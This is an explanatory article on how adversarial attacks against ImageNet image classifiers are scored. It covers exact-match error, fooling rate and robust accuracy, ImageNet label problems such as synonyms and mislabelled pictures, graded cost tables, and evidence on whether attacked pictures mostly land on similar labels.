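# Scoring adversarial attacks on classifiers whose labels are close in meaning

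## How attacks on classifiers are scored

An image classifier is a program that gives a picture one label from a fixed list, such as "husky" or "aeroplane". An adversarial attack alters the picture, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers use such attacks to probe the security of classifiers and to compare their robustness, and both uses need a score. The usual score counts every wrong label as a full success, so turning "laptop" into "notebook" scores the same as turning "dog" into "aeroplane".

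Several researchers have proposed grading errors by how far apart the correct and predicted labels are in meaning. The ranking of two attacks can reverse depending on where the grades come from. Papers also differ in how they count errors before grading them.

### From scores to a label

Most classifiers in this literature are neural networks. Carlini and Wagner (2016) describe the usual design in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. The network computes a number, called a logit, for each label on its list. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, which people read as probabilities, and the classifier outputs the label with the largest one. The classifier cannot answer "some kind of sled dog" unless that phrase is on the list. If "husky" gets 0.41 and another sled dog gets 0.40, the output is "husky", and a very small change to the picture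 can reverse their order. In the formulas below, f(x) is the label the classifier gives picture x, and y is the label on record as correct.

The top-k predictions are the k labels with the highest scores. Top-1 scoring counts an answer as correct only if the recorded label ranks first, while top-5 scoring counts it as correct if that label is anywhere in the first five. The two scores can differ greatly. According to *Improving Zero-shot Generalization and Robustness of Multi-modal Models* (2022), 82% of the pictures in the class "husky" had the right label in the top five but a different label in first place.

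### What an attacker may change

An adversarial example has to stay close to the original picture, or the attacker could just replace a picture of a dog with one of an aeroplane. Carlini and Wagner list three common ways to measure closeness. The L0 distance counts the altered pixels, the L2 distance is the straight-line distance between the two pictures when they are treated as lists of numbers, and the L∞ distance is the largest change to any single number. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard of robust classifiers with fixed limits on these changes. For the large pictures in the ImageNet dataset, the L∞ limit is 4/255, which means that each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, may change by at most 4.

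The limit also lets researchers keep using the original picture's label. Croce and colleagues rely on thresholds small enough that the true label should stay the same. A stricter definition would compare the classifier's answer with the true label of the altered picture, but *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out that this label is usually unavailable.

An untargeted attack accepts any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a specific wrong label chosen in advance, and some targets are much harder to reach than others. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for three cases: a random target, the easiest target and the hardest. They describe an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate version of trying every target and keeping the closest result. An untargeted attack thus tends to end at the nearest wrong label, which for a husky may well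 be another sled dog.

In a transferred attack, the attacker makes an adversarial example on one model and tries it on another. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two outcomes. Suppose an attacker alters a husky picture until the first model labels it "cat". If the second model also labels it "cat", the targeted attack has transferred. If the second model labels it "wolf", only an untargeted attack has transferred. Because targeted transfer succeeds far less often, many papers report untargeted transfer without any analysis of which label the second model gave.

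### Counting successes

Write x′ for the altered version of picture x, N for the number of pictures, and 1[…] for a quantity that is 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Exact-match error counts every label other than the recorded one as a full error:

exact-match error = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ y]

The fooling rate compares the classifier with itself. It is the share of pictures whose predicted label changes under attack, whatever it changes to:

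fooling rate = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x′) ≠ f(x)]

*Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) used this measure for a single pattern of noise added to every picture. It tested one pattern for each of six networks of the time, with an L∞ limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. The patterns changed the labels of between 77.8% and 93.7% of 50,000 ImageNet pictures, depending on the network. The pattern for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels on each of the other five networks. Because labels near a boundary flip easily, these results should be compared with the effect of random noise. In *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2018), random noise within the same limit changed between 8.4% and 12.9% of labels on the same six networks.

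Robust accuracy asks for more than survival of one attack. It is the share of pictures that keep their correct label under every allowed change δ:

robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ]

Nobody can check every allowed change to a large picture, so researchers run the strongest attacks they have and count the pictures that survive. This count is an upper bound, because a better attack might break some of the survivors. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in a fixed order and stops testing a picture once the classifier gives it any wrong label.

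If the classifier labels every unaltered picture correctly, f(x) equals y for each picture, and the fooling rate equals the exact-match error. The two can differ when some of the clean predictions are wrong. For example, suppose ten pictures of huskies all have the recorded label "husky", and the classifier labels six of them correctly before the attack.

| Pictures | Label before attack | Label under attack | Exact-match error? | Label changed? |
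|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | husky | husky | no | no |
| 4 | husky | wolf | yes | yes |
| 1 | wolf | husky | no | yes |
| 2 | wolf | wolf | yes | no |
| 1 | wolf | cat | yes | yes |

The exact-match error under attack is 7 in 10, and the fooling rate is 6 in 10. The picture in the third row adds to the fooling rate even though the attack corrected a mistake. This can happen when an attack pushes the classifier away from its first answer, whether or not that answer was right. The two pictures in the fourth row add to the error even though the attack did not change their labels. Robust accuracy is at most 2 in 10, because the unaltered picture is one of the allowed versions, so misclassifying it already counts as a failure.

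Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort pictures into these same five groups. The fall in accuracy is the number of newly wrong pictures minus the number of newly right ones, here 4 − 1 = 3. The number of changed labels is the sum of those two groups and the pictures that went from one wrong label to another, here 4 + 1 + 1 = 6. So a classifier can look stable on one measure and unstable on the other. In the extreme case, a classifier that is nearly always wrong but never changes its answer has a fooling rate of zero.

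Many papers avoid the problem by dropping the pictures that the classifier got wrong before the attack. The share of the remaining pictures that the classifier gets wrong after the attack is usually called the attack success rate, and in the example it is 4 in 6. Ozbulak and colleagues kept only the 19,025 ImageNet pictures that all seven of their models labelled correctly. But when pictures are filtered separately for each model, as in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026), the denominators can differ, and two success rates may describe different pictures.

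A reader cannot safely work out the attack success rate from two published accuracies. In the example, the number of correct answers falls from 6 to 3, which suggests a success rate of 3 in 6, but the true rate is 4 in 6. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) measured this gap for 36 models and 19 attacks in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. The estimate from accuracies was 3.09 percentage points too low on average, because some wrong answers became right under attack.

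The names of the metrics also vary. *SAIPAS* (2025), a paper on attacks against radar image recognition, uses "fooling rate" for what most others call attack success rate, so anyone comparing two fooling rates has to check the formulas first.

None of these counts depends on which wrong label the classifier gives. Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020) objected to this in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*. One of their remedies, the "fooling rate at rank K", counts an attack as successful only if it pushes the original label out of the top K. They tested it on 10,000 correctly labelled ImageNet pictures with DeepFool, an attack that searches for the nearest boundary between two labels. DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place, and in almost all cases it only swapped the first and second labels, which an ordinary fooling rate would not show.

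### ImageNet and its thousand labels

The list of labels determines how much it matters which wrong label a classifier gives. In most of these experiments the list comes from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million pictures organised by WordNet. WordNet is a database of English words that groups synonyms into "synsets" and arranges these in a hierarchy from general to specific, so that "dog" sits above the individual breeds. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the yearly competition that made a subset of ImageNet famous. The subset has 1,000 synsets as its labels, about 1.28 million training pictures and 50,000 validation pictures, 50 for each label. In papers on attacks, "ImageNet" nearly always means this subset.

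The ImageNet challenge organisers chose the 1,000 synsets so that none is an ancestor of another in the hierarchy, which means "dog" and "husky" cannot both be labels. In 2012 they replaced 90 of the labels with dog breeds to test finer distinctions, bringing the number of breeds to 120. A picture of a husky therefore has 119 wrong labels that are also dogs. An earlier competition, PASCAL VOC, had 20 labels, with only one for all dogs, so confusing two sled dogs would not have counted as an error. Exact-match scoring therefore depends on a judgement of similarity that people made when they drew up the list of labels.

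Each picture has one recorded label, even when it shows several things. Paid workers voted on whether candidate pictures for a given synset contained the object, rather than choosing the best of 1,000 labels. Russakovsky and colleagues found five annotation errors in 1,500 test pictures, so the recorded object is almost always present. But a picture labelled "strawberry" may also contain an apple, and the organisers adopted the top-5 score so that a classifier could name both without penalty.

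Most work on attacks still uses exact match on the classifier's top prediction. The survey *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) gives attack success rate as the primary measure for classifiers, counting any misclassification as a success. *VanillaBench* (2026) compares 30 ImageNet models from RobustBench by top-1 accuracy, with and without AutoAttack.

### The cost table

A cost table makes the choice of score explicit. It has a row for each correct label and a column for each predicted label, and the entry C(correct, predicted) is the penalty for that pair. The score of an attack is the average penalty:

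average cost = (1/N) · Σ C(y, f(x′))

Exact match uses a table with 0 on the diagonal, where the two labels agree, and 1 everywhere else. The fooling rate uses the same table but looks up the row for the clean prediction f(x) instead of the recorded label y. A graded score keeps the zeros on the diagonal but has other numbers elsewhere. The table for ImageNet has 999,000 entries off the diagonal, so in practice a formula has to supply them.

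The ImageNet competition once used a graded score. The penalty for a wrong label was the height, in the WordNet hierarchy, of the lowest category that contains both the wrong label and the correct one, so confusing two dog breeds was penalised less than confusing a dog with a container ship. Russakovsky and colleagues found that this score, top-1 error and top-5 error all ranked the competing programs in the same order, and from 2012 the organisers used top-5 error alone. That simplification was sensible for a competition on unaltered pictures. But the matching rankings are weak evidence that attacks can be compared without a graded score, because one attack may produce the nearest wrong label while another produces a distant one, and the graded score measures that difference.

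The table lists four wrong answers for one picture of a husky. The numbers in the last two columns are invented for illustration. The first of these columns grades the answers by general similarity. The second grades them for a sheep farmer who cares only whether the classifier answers "wolf", which makes the farmer's camera sound an alarm.

| Prediction for a husky | Exact match | Graded by similarity | Farmer's wolf alarm |
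|---|---|---|---|
| another sled dog | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| wolf | 1 | 0.3 | 1 |
| cat | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| aeroplane | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose we run three attacks on the same ten husky pictures, all of which the classifier initially labels correctly. Attack A changes eight of the labels to another sled dog, attack B changes three to aeroplane, and attack C changes two to wolf. Under exact match, the average penalties for A, B and C are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.2, so A is the strongest attack. Grading by similarity gives 0.08, 0.3 and 0.06, so B is the strongest. The farmer's table gives 0, 0 and 0.2, so only C counts as harmful.

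All three calculations use the same predictions, so the predictions can't be used to choose between the tables. Similarity isn't a reliable guide to harm either, because the farmer's one costly error is confusing two animals that look much alike. A researcher therefore needs some other basis for choosing which table to use to score an attack.

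## What makes two labels confusable

Exact match counts some labels as errors even though they correctly describe the picture, so a researcher has to check whether a label is wrong before judging how bad the error is. Pairs of confusable labels fall into four cases.

| Case | Recorded label | Predicted label | Is the prediction true of the picture? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | laptop | notebook | Yes, and so is the reverse |
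| One label contains the other | African elephant | tusker | Yes, but the reverse may be false |
| Several labelled objects | desk | monitor | Only if the picture also shows a monitor |
| Look-alikes | kuvasz | Great Pyrenees | No, these are two breeds of large white dog |

### The four cases

ImageNet has a few pairs of labels that name the same thing. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) lists "laptop" and "notebook", "monitor" and "screen", "missile" and "projectile missile", and "sunglass" and "sunglasses". WordNet defines a sunglass as a convex lens for starting fires, but *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) reports that the pictures under that label show ordinary sunglasses. So whether two labels are the same depends on the pictures people collected for them as well as the words.

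In other pairs, one label contains the other. Some of these pairs were allowed despite the organisers' rule against ancestor labels, presumably because WordNet's hierarchy does not record the relation. Vasudevan and colleagues treat every African or Indian elephant as a tusker, every coffee mug as a cup, every bathtub as a tub, and every Siberian husky or malamute as an Eskimo dog. If an attack changes "husky" to "Eskimo dog", the new label is therefore true on their reading, while "malamute" would be false. The reverse change, from "Eskimo dog" to "husky", may produce a false label, because an Eskimo dog need not be a husky.

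Many pictures show several things that have labels of their own. A picture of a sports car nearly always includes a car wheel, and desktop computers usually stand next to monitors and keyboards. The recorded label is the one the dataset's makers were collecting pictures for. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found in *Are we done with ImageNet?* that 87% of pictures labelled "desktop computer" also show a monitor and 78% a keyboard. On these pictures, a classifier that picked one of the true labels at random would match the recorded one only 29.9% of the time, but two networks trained on ImageNet matched it 71.1% of the time. Beyer and colleagues conclude that such networks have learned the biases of the labelling process. An attack that changes "desktop computer" to "monitor" on a picture showing both may disrupt only this learned bias.

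Look-alikes differ from the other cases because the predicted label is false. A kuvasz is not a Great Pyrenees, even if few people could tell them apart. But the distinction isn't always clear. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the validation pictures for four members of the weasel family. The expert found that the label was right for 68% of the pictures labelled mink, 44% for weasel, 32% for polecat and 2% for black-footed ferret. Most of the pictures in the last group showed domestic ferrets. Vasudevan and colleagues merge all four labels into one. The animals are distinct, but so many pictures are mislabelled that the labels no longer separate them.

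### Laptop and notebook

WordNet defines a laptop as "a portable computer small enough to use in your lap" and a notebook as "a small compact portable computer". Kisel and colleagues point out that the laptop definition falls within the notebook definition, and that people now use the two words interchangeably. They then checked how a classifier handles the pair without an adversarial attack.

The classifier was OpenCLIP, an open-source model that turns pictures and text into vectors and picks the label whose vector is closest to the picture's. It works "zero-shot", meaning it was not trained on ImageNet's labels. Kisel and colleagues ran it on ImageNet's training pictures for the two classes.

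| Recorded label | OpenCLIP says "laptop" | OpenCLIP says "notebook" | OpenCLIP says something else |
|---|---|---|---|
| laptop | 35.8% | 44.6% | 19.6% |
| notebook | 17.2% | 65.8% | 17.0% |

The model labels laptop pictures "notebook" more often than "laptop". Among the pictures it gave one of these two labels, its answer matches the recorded label for about 45% of the laptops and 79% of the notebooks. The average is 62%, compared with 50% for guessing at random between the two.

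Even this slight preference depends on the label's wording. In a separate test, OpenCLIP recognised 16% of the notebook pictures when the label was ImageNet's original name, "notebook, notebook computer". With the shorter label "notebook computer", it recognised 66% of the same pictures.

Suppose an attack changes the label of a laptop picture from "laptop" to "notebook". Exact match counts this as a full success, but "notebook" is also true of the picture, and is the label OpenCLIP gives most often to unaltered pictures of this class. If the attack instead changes the label of a laptop picture from "notebook" to "laptop", exact match counts it as a correction. Neither change shows whether the classifier can recognise a portable computer.

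The swap shows that the attacker can change the classifier's answer, which matters to someone studying how stable the answers are. But we can't tell from it whether the same attacker could have reached "aeroplane", because an untargeted attack may have stopped once it reached "notebook".

OpenCLIP's numbers may not carry over to classifiers trained on ImageNet. Such a classifier could separate the two labels better by learning accidental differences between their pictures, as the networks in Beyer's study seem to have done for desktop computers. An attack would then destroy a distinction that the classifier had learned but that would mean nothing to a person.

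### What relabelling found

Several groups have re-examined ImageNet's validation pictures. Beyer and colleagues gathered candidate labels for each picture from the predictions of six classifiers. They kept the recorded label where all the classifiers agreed with it, which left 24,889 pictures to check. For these, five paid raters looked at up to eight candidates side by side and said whether each was present. The original workers had judged one label at a time, so someone who saw only "passenger car" might accept a picture of a school bus.

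Beyer and colleagues found that about 29% of the pictures they checked showed several labelled objects or an object with more than one name on the label list. These roughly 7,200 pictures made up 14% of the validation set. They then scored a prediction as correct if it matched any label the raters had accepted. By this standard, the original ImageNet labels were 90.0% correct, and two classifiers were about 90.5% correct.

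Vasudevan and colleagues ran a very large classifier on 20,000 validation pictures for which an earlier panel had recorded every label it judged valid. The classifier made 676 apparent mistakes. A panel of five co-authors reviewed each one and found that 298 of them, or 44%, were not clear mistakes, because the prediction was correct or debatable, or the recorded label was faulty.

The panel graded the remaining 378 mistakes by severity. A mistake was "major" if a person who understands the labels would find it obviously wrong, such as calling a picture of dough a jigsaw puzzle. Calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees was "minor". The panel rated 155 mistakes as major, which is about 41% of the 378 and 23% of all 676 apparent mistakes. The 41% is sometimes quoted as if it applied to all 676. The panel also classed 64% of the 378 as confusions between two similar kinds of animal or object, making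 this the most common type of real error. A strong classifier made these errors on unaltered pictures, and an attack may produce a different mix.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabeled the pictures from scratch. Seven trained annotators drew a box around every immediately noticeable object that has an ImageNet label. They worked through related classes together and could consult suggestions from several models. Judged against the resulting labels, called ReImageNet, about 12% of the recorded labels are wrong, including those for the 3.8% of pictures that show nothing on the list. More than one label is valid for 33.3% of the pictures. The annotators are still making a second pass, but Volkov and colleagues expect only minor changes.

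The annotators found several labels in more than twice the share of pictures that Beyer and colleagues did, mainly because they looked harder. At first they tried to label every visible object, but they gave up after finding objects only a few dozen pixels wide, which a person could recognise only by zooming in and guessing from the surroundings. So there is no single true figure for how many ImageNet pictures show several labelled objects.

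*Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), an earlier part of the same project, relabelled 31,250 pictures from 625 of the 1,000 classes. It left out most wildlife that only an expert could identify, but kept the dog breeds. It found several valid labels for 37.9% of the pictures. Five multimodal models, which are language models that also accept pictures, scored between 6.0 and 10.8 percentage points higher on the new labels than on the old ones. Three classifiers trained on ImageNet changed by between −0.1 and +1.3 points. The old labels put the multimodal models at a greater disadvantage because those models had never learned ImageNet's labelling habits. Volkov and colleagues later saw the same pattern on all 1,000 classes, with gains of 5 to 6 points for newer multimodal models such as GPT-5.4.

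Relabelling can leave a classifier's accuracy almost unchanged while changing which pictures count as correct. EVA-02, the strongest classifier in the 625-class study, scored 90.13% on the old labels and 90.04% on the new ones, but only 84.37% of the pictures counted as correct under both. Part of the gap arises because the study counts any answer as correct for pictures with no valid label. The change matters for attack success rates because they depend on which pictures the classifier got right before the attack.

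When an image's recorded label is wrong, an attack that corrects the classifier can be scored as a success. One of the images whose labels Volkov and colleagues corrected has the recorded label "Saharan horned viper" but shows a sidewinder, a different snake that looks almost identical. If a classifier gives the recorded label and an attack changes its answer to "sidewinder", exact match counts the attack as successful, although the classifier is now right.

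Wrong labels are more common among pictures that are hard to classify. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) ran 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet over the validation set and found 1,892 pictures that all of them got wrong. According to ReImageNet, 61% of these had a wrong recorded label, compared with 11.1% of all pictures. Another 26% had a correct label but showed several labelled objects. Only 11% showed a single, correctly labelled object, which is what a researcher looking for hard pictures would want. Some benchmarks consist of pictures that classifiers got wrong, so anyone testing attacks on such a benchmark should check its labels first. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the pictures taken from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

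None of these relabellings is final. Guo found that, for 86% of the pictures, Beyer's labels and ReImageNet agree on whether the recorded label is right. In the 625-class study, annotators looked again at pictures where they had rejected the recorded label and where the label from GPT-4o, a multimodal model from 2024, differed from their replacement. In about half of these cases, they adopted GPT-4o's label or added it to their own.

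### Remedies that keep a yes-or-no score

Researchers have proposed several repairs that still count each prediction as right or wrong. One is to treat labels that mean the same thing as interchangeable, so the cost table has a 0 for mistaking "laptop" for "notebook" and for the reverse. Kisel and colleagues suggested either this or combining the two classes into one with 2,600 training pictures.

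Merging two labels from the start can give a different result from changing the cost table afterwards. Suppose a classifier gives a picture 0.30 for "laptop", 0.30 for "notebook" and 0.40 for "desk". It answers "desk", and changing the cost table afterwards does not help. A single merged label might have scored 0.60 and won. An attacker can exploit the split because a third label only has to beat the larger of the two scores, not their sum.

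In *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset*, Kertész (2021) merged interchangeable classes before training by moving all the pictures of one class into its synonym. He left a single black picture in the emptied class so that the network kept its 1,000 outputs. Kertész says that the merges affect about 0.04% of the dataset, but a single class makes up about 0.1% of it, so 0.04 was probably meant as a fraction, or 4%. Two small networks improved by 2 to 2.4% after the full clean-up, which also corrected some labels and removed some pictures, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

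Merging works well only for labels with the same meaning. If "husky" and "malamute" both merge with "Eskimo dog", they also merge with each other, which hides the real error of mistaking one breed for the other. Vasudevan and colleagues avoid this by accepting "Eskimo dog" for a husky without automatically accepting "husky" for an Eskimo dog. Merging also doesn't work for "desk" and "monitor", because "monitor" is correct only when the picture shows a monitor.

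A more flexible remedy is to accept any valid label. Write L(x) for the set of labels that annotators found to be true of picture x. Volkov and colleagues extend this set with synonyms:

L*(x) = L(x) together with every label equivalent to one in L(x)

A prediction is an error only if it lies outside L*(x). The cost table then needs a row for each set of valid labels instead of one for each single label. Robust accuracy changes in the same way:

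robust accuracy = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x + δ) is in L*(x) for every allowed δ]

The attacker now has to push the classifier out of the whole set, so the attack has to run again with that goal. Only rescoring old adversarial examples tends to make a classifier look more robust than it is, because an attack that stopped at "notebook" now counts as a failure, even though it might have reached "toaster" if it had kept going.

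Accepting any valid label fixes the first three cases if the sets of valid labels are complete, but they may not be. Annotators mostly reviewed labels that models had suggested for unaltered pictures, so an attack may produce a correct label that nobody considered. When Vasudevan and colleagues tested a second classifier, it made 198 predictions that no panel had reviewed, and 92 of them were correct or exposed a problem with the recorded label.

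The rule can also be too generous. One ImageNet picture with the recorded label "computer mouse" has eight valid labels in ReImageNet, including "desk", "window shade" and "sweatshirt". An attack that changes the prediction from "computer mouse" to "sweatshirt" would count as a failure, even if the mouse is what the user cares about. ReImageNet marks the dominant objects, which would allow a stricter rule. Volkov and colleagues also cut out 38,628 regions that each contain exactly one labelled object. This restores a single right answer but makes the task harder. The eight models they tested scored about 10 to 14 points lower on these regions than on whole pictures.

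Pictures with no valid label need a separate scoring rule. Volkov and colleagues leave them out, while the 625-class study counts every answer to them as correct. If a researcher scored attacks by the second rule, no attack could succeed on those pictures, so every classifier would have a robust accuracy of at least 4.3%.

The bluntest remedy is to drop confusable classes. Kisel and colleagues (2024) identified 151 problem classes in 48 groups, covering synonyms, containment, parts of objects and things that usually appear together. OpenCLIP correctly classified 73.5% of the validation images in these classes and 86.6% of those in other classes. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference because they searched for problem groups among classes that another classifier already did badly on.

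Dropping one label from each pair removes the conflict between synonyms and also works for containment. It helps less when objects appear in the same picture by chance, because almost any two labels can occur together that way. Removing pictures with several objects would fix this, but Kisel and colleagues thought there were too many such pictures for this to be practical in standard testing.

A shorter list of labels also changes the test. Guo repeated the selection rule of ImageNet-A, a benchmark of pictures that a classifier gets wrong when it may choose among only 200 of the 1,000 labels. Of the pictures that passed this rule, 24.1% had a wrong recorded label, compared with the 60.4% Guo would have expected from the pattern for the full list. Attackers also have fewer wrong labels to reach on a short list, so robust accuracy on 200 labels can't be compared with robust accuracy on 1,000.

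The next table applies the three remedies to five changes an attack might make. "Dropped" means the picture or the competing label has been removed from the test.

| Change under attack | Exact match | Merge synonyms | Accept any valid label | Drop confusable classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| laptop → notebook | error | correct | correct | dropped |
| African elephant → tusker | error | error | correct | dropped |
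| desk → monitor, both visible | error | error | correct | dropped if the pair is on the list |
| kuvasz → Great Pyrenees | error | error | error | error |
| kuvasz → aeroplane | error | error | error | error |

The last two rows are the same in every column because all three remedies test whether the predicted label is true, and neither "Great Pyrenees" nor "aeroplane" is true of a kuvasz.

A researcher could go further and merge all 120 dog breeds into "dog", or drop all but one of them. Confusion between breeds would then not affect the score, as in the older PASCAL VOC competition, but the test would no longer measure whether a classifier can tell breeds apart. Merging only the most similar breeds brings back the sled-dog problem. Each breed may resemble the next in a long chain whose two ends look nothing alike, so merging every neighbouring pair would merge the whole chain.

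Better annotation won't settle the matter either, although breeds do have labelling problems. Vasudevan and colleagues found 797 validation pictures that also appear, pixel for pixel, in the training set under a different label, often that of a similar breed. But even if an expert corrected every label, mistaking a kuvasz for a Great Pyrenees would still be an error. It would be a smaller error than calling the dog an aeroplane, so the cost table needs a number between 0 and 1 for it.

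## Does exact match overstate attack success?

Some researchers argue that near misses, such as calling a kuvasz a Great Pyrenees, make attacks look more damaging than they are. The argument has three premises:

1. Many attacked pictures end up with a label similar to the correct one.
2. Mistaking a thing for something similar does less harm than mistaking it for something unrelated.
3. People read an attack's success rate as a measure of harm.

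If all three are true, the success rate overstates the harm.

### Where attacked pictures land

The main evidence for near misses comes from Ozbulak and colleagues, who recorded which wrong label each transferred adversarial example received. They selected their 19,025 pictures using five older convolutional networks, including AlexNet and ResNet-50, and two vision transformers, which were new at the time.

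Ozbulak and colleagues used two attacks. Projected gradient descent (PGD) changes an image in many small steps, each pushing the classifier's output in the direction the attacker wants, and keeps the total change within a set limit. Carlini and Wagner's attack searches for the smallest L2 change that works. Ozbulak and colleagues made each adversarial example on one network and tested it on the other six. They obtained 289,244 successful transfers, about 60% of them from PGD.

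In 71.1% of these transfers, the new label was already among the second network's top five for the unaltered picture. The correct label ranked first, so only four of the 999 wrong labels could be in the top five. A wrong label picked at random would be one of those four 0.4% of the time.

The paper also gives a raw count of 215,717 and calls it "approximately 71%", but 215,717 is 74.6% of 289,244. The count is probably the mistake, because the separate rates for the two attacks, 71.5% and 70.5%, combine to 71.1%.

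A classifier's second-choice label may not be close in meaning to the correct one, so Ozbulak and colleagues also grouped the labels by their place in WordNet. They then counted how often an attacked picture's new label was in the same group as the correct one. The "chance" column below shows how often a wrong label picked at random would be in that group. For the 130 canine labels, which cover dog breeds and their wild relatives, the chance is 129 in 999.

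| Group | Labels in group | Stayed in group | Chance | Landed in clean top five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canine | 130 | 84.6% | 12.9% | 75.7% |
| Bird | 59 | 71.4% | 5.8% | 71.3% |
| Wheeled vehicle | 43 | 58.6% | 4.2% | 80.0% |
| Feline | 13 | 51.3% | 1.2% | 75.9% |
| Musical instrument | 26 | 38.6% | 2.5% | 74.1% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 12.6% | 1.2% | 64.9% |
| Mechanism | 12 | 1.6% | 1.1% | 63.8% |

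The feline figure is stronger evidence than the canine figure, though the canine figure stands out more. Dogs have so many labels that a random error would often land on another dog label. Cats have few labels, yet attacked cat images still received labels from the cat group about 43 times as often as chance would predict.

The pattern is much weaker for many man-made objects. Attacked pictures of mechanisms were hardly ever classified as another mechanism, although most were given a label that was already among the network's likely predictions. So a label can be close to the original according to the classifier but not according to WordNet.

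The 71.1% is hard to generalise because it is a share of successful transfers, and some pictures contributed many more transfers than others. Canines made up 13% of the pictures but 18% of the transfers. *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks* (Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues, 2021), the companion study that produced the adversarial examples, found that pictures transferred more often when the network's second-ranked class was nearly as probable as its first (correlation 0.58 for PGD). The successful transfers therefore include unusually many from pictures that already had a strong runner-up class.

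Ozbulak and colleagues also allowed a large L∞ change, 38/255, because they wanted many transfers to study. That is more than nine times the RobustBench limit, which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) also uses. For 9,615 of the 19,025 pictures, plain noise or a change in contrast within the larger limit was enough to make at least one of the seven networks choose a wrong label. Some of the near misses may therefore result from degrading the picture in general, rather than from the attack specifically.

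Other attacks often produce labels far in meaning from the correct ones. When Mopuri and colleagues added one universal pattern of noise to all 50,000 validation pictures, the labels from the GoogLeNet network covered only 17% of the categories. *Almost for Free* (2026) describes an attack that passes every picture through a small image filter. In one setting, 39.1% of the successful attacks on a ResNet produced the label "window screen", and no other label accounted for more than 1.6%. With a stronger filter, "swing" accounted for 20.1% and "mountain bike" for 10.4%. Both attacks are untargeted, but labels this common can't all be similar to the pictures' correct labels. The first premise is therefore true of only some attacks.

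No one appears to have published a repeat of Ozbulak's count on classifiers from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work is *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), which uses trees of categories to train CLIP, the model that OpenCLIP reproduces, to resist attacks. It reports a mean robustness gain of 6.4% over an earlier method, but robust accuracy doesn't show which wrong labels the model still predicts.

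### How far the correct label falls

Instead of asking which label won, one can ask what happened to the label that lost. The fooling rate at rank K, from Mopuri and colleagues, can be written as:

fooling rate at rank K = (1/N) · Σ 1[f(x) is not among the K highest-scoring labels for x′]

With K = 1 this is the ordinary fooling rate.

Mopuri and colleagues ran DeepFool and six other attacks on their 10,000 pictures, using four networks: CaffeNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. For most attacks the L∞ limit was 10 on the 0–255 scale, but DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack have no such limit and look for a small change instead. They computed the rate for seven values of K between 1 and 100, and summarised each curve by the area under it. A larger area means the attack pushed the original label further down.

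| Attack | How it works | Area under the curve, lowest to highest of four networks |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | many small steps away from the correct label | 0.68–0.83 |
| I-FGSM-LL | many small steps towards the least likely label | 0.43–0.66 |
| FGSM | one large step away from the correct label | 0.19–0.70 |
| GD-UAP | one pattern for all pictures, made without data | 0.29–0.58 |
| UAP | one pattern for all pictures, made from data | 0.28–0.40 |
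| Carlini and Wagner | smallest change that works | 0.02 |
| DeepFool | step across the nearest boundary | 0.02 |

An ordinary fooling rate would not show most of the difference between PGD and DeepFool. But the low score for Carlini and Wagner's attack depends partly on its settings. When Mopuri and colleagues used larger steps for that attack, it scored better on their measures and distorted the pictures more.

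The original label can fall far in rank even when the new label is close in meaning. With so many dog breeds on the list, "husky" could drop to 100th place while all the labels above it are dogs. Something like this seems to happen with PGD. Mopuri and colleagues tested GoogLeNet on 800 dog pictures from 117 breeds and found that attacks tailored to each picture very often changed the predicted label from one breed to another. They write that PGD achieves "significant fooling (> 85%)" by confusing visually similar categories, although it also demotes the original label more than any other attack they tested.

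DeepFool may also move a label into first place that is unrelated in meaning to the original one. In one example, the two labels were "brain coral" and "jackfruit", which name things with similar textures. Mopuri and colleagues proposed separate scores for distance in WordNet and distance in the classifier's weights, because a label's rank measures neither.

In *Learning Ordered Top-k Adversarial Attacks via Adversarial Distillation*, Zhang and Wu measured the same fall in rank on ResNet-50 with 1,000 images. They ran Carlini and Wagner's attack with two computing budgets and compared it with three untargeted attacks. One of these was MI-FGSM, a version of PGD that carries momentum from one step to the next.

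| Attack | Success rate | Correct label still in top five | Average rank of correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner, 1,000 steps per trial | 100% | 87.0% | 2.6 |
| Carlini and Wagner, 30 steps per trial | 99.9% | 50.5% | 20.4 |
| FGSM | 80.7% | 37.8% | 44.2 |
| PGD | 100% | 6.7% | 306.5 |
| MI-FGSM | 99.9% | 1.9% | 404.4 |

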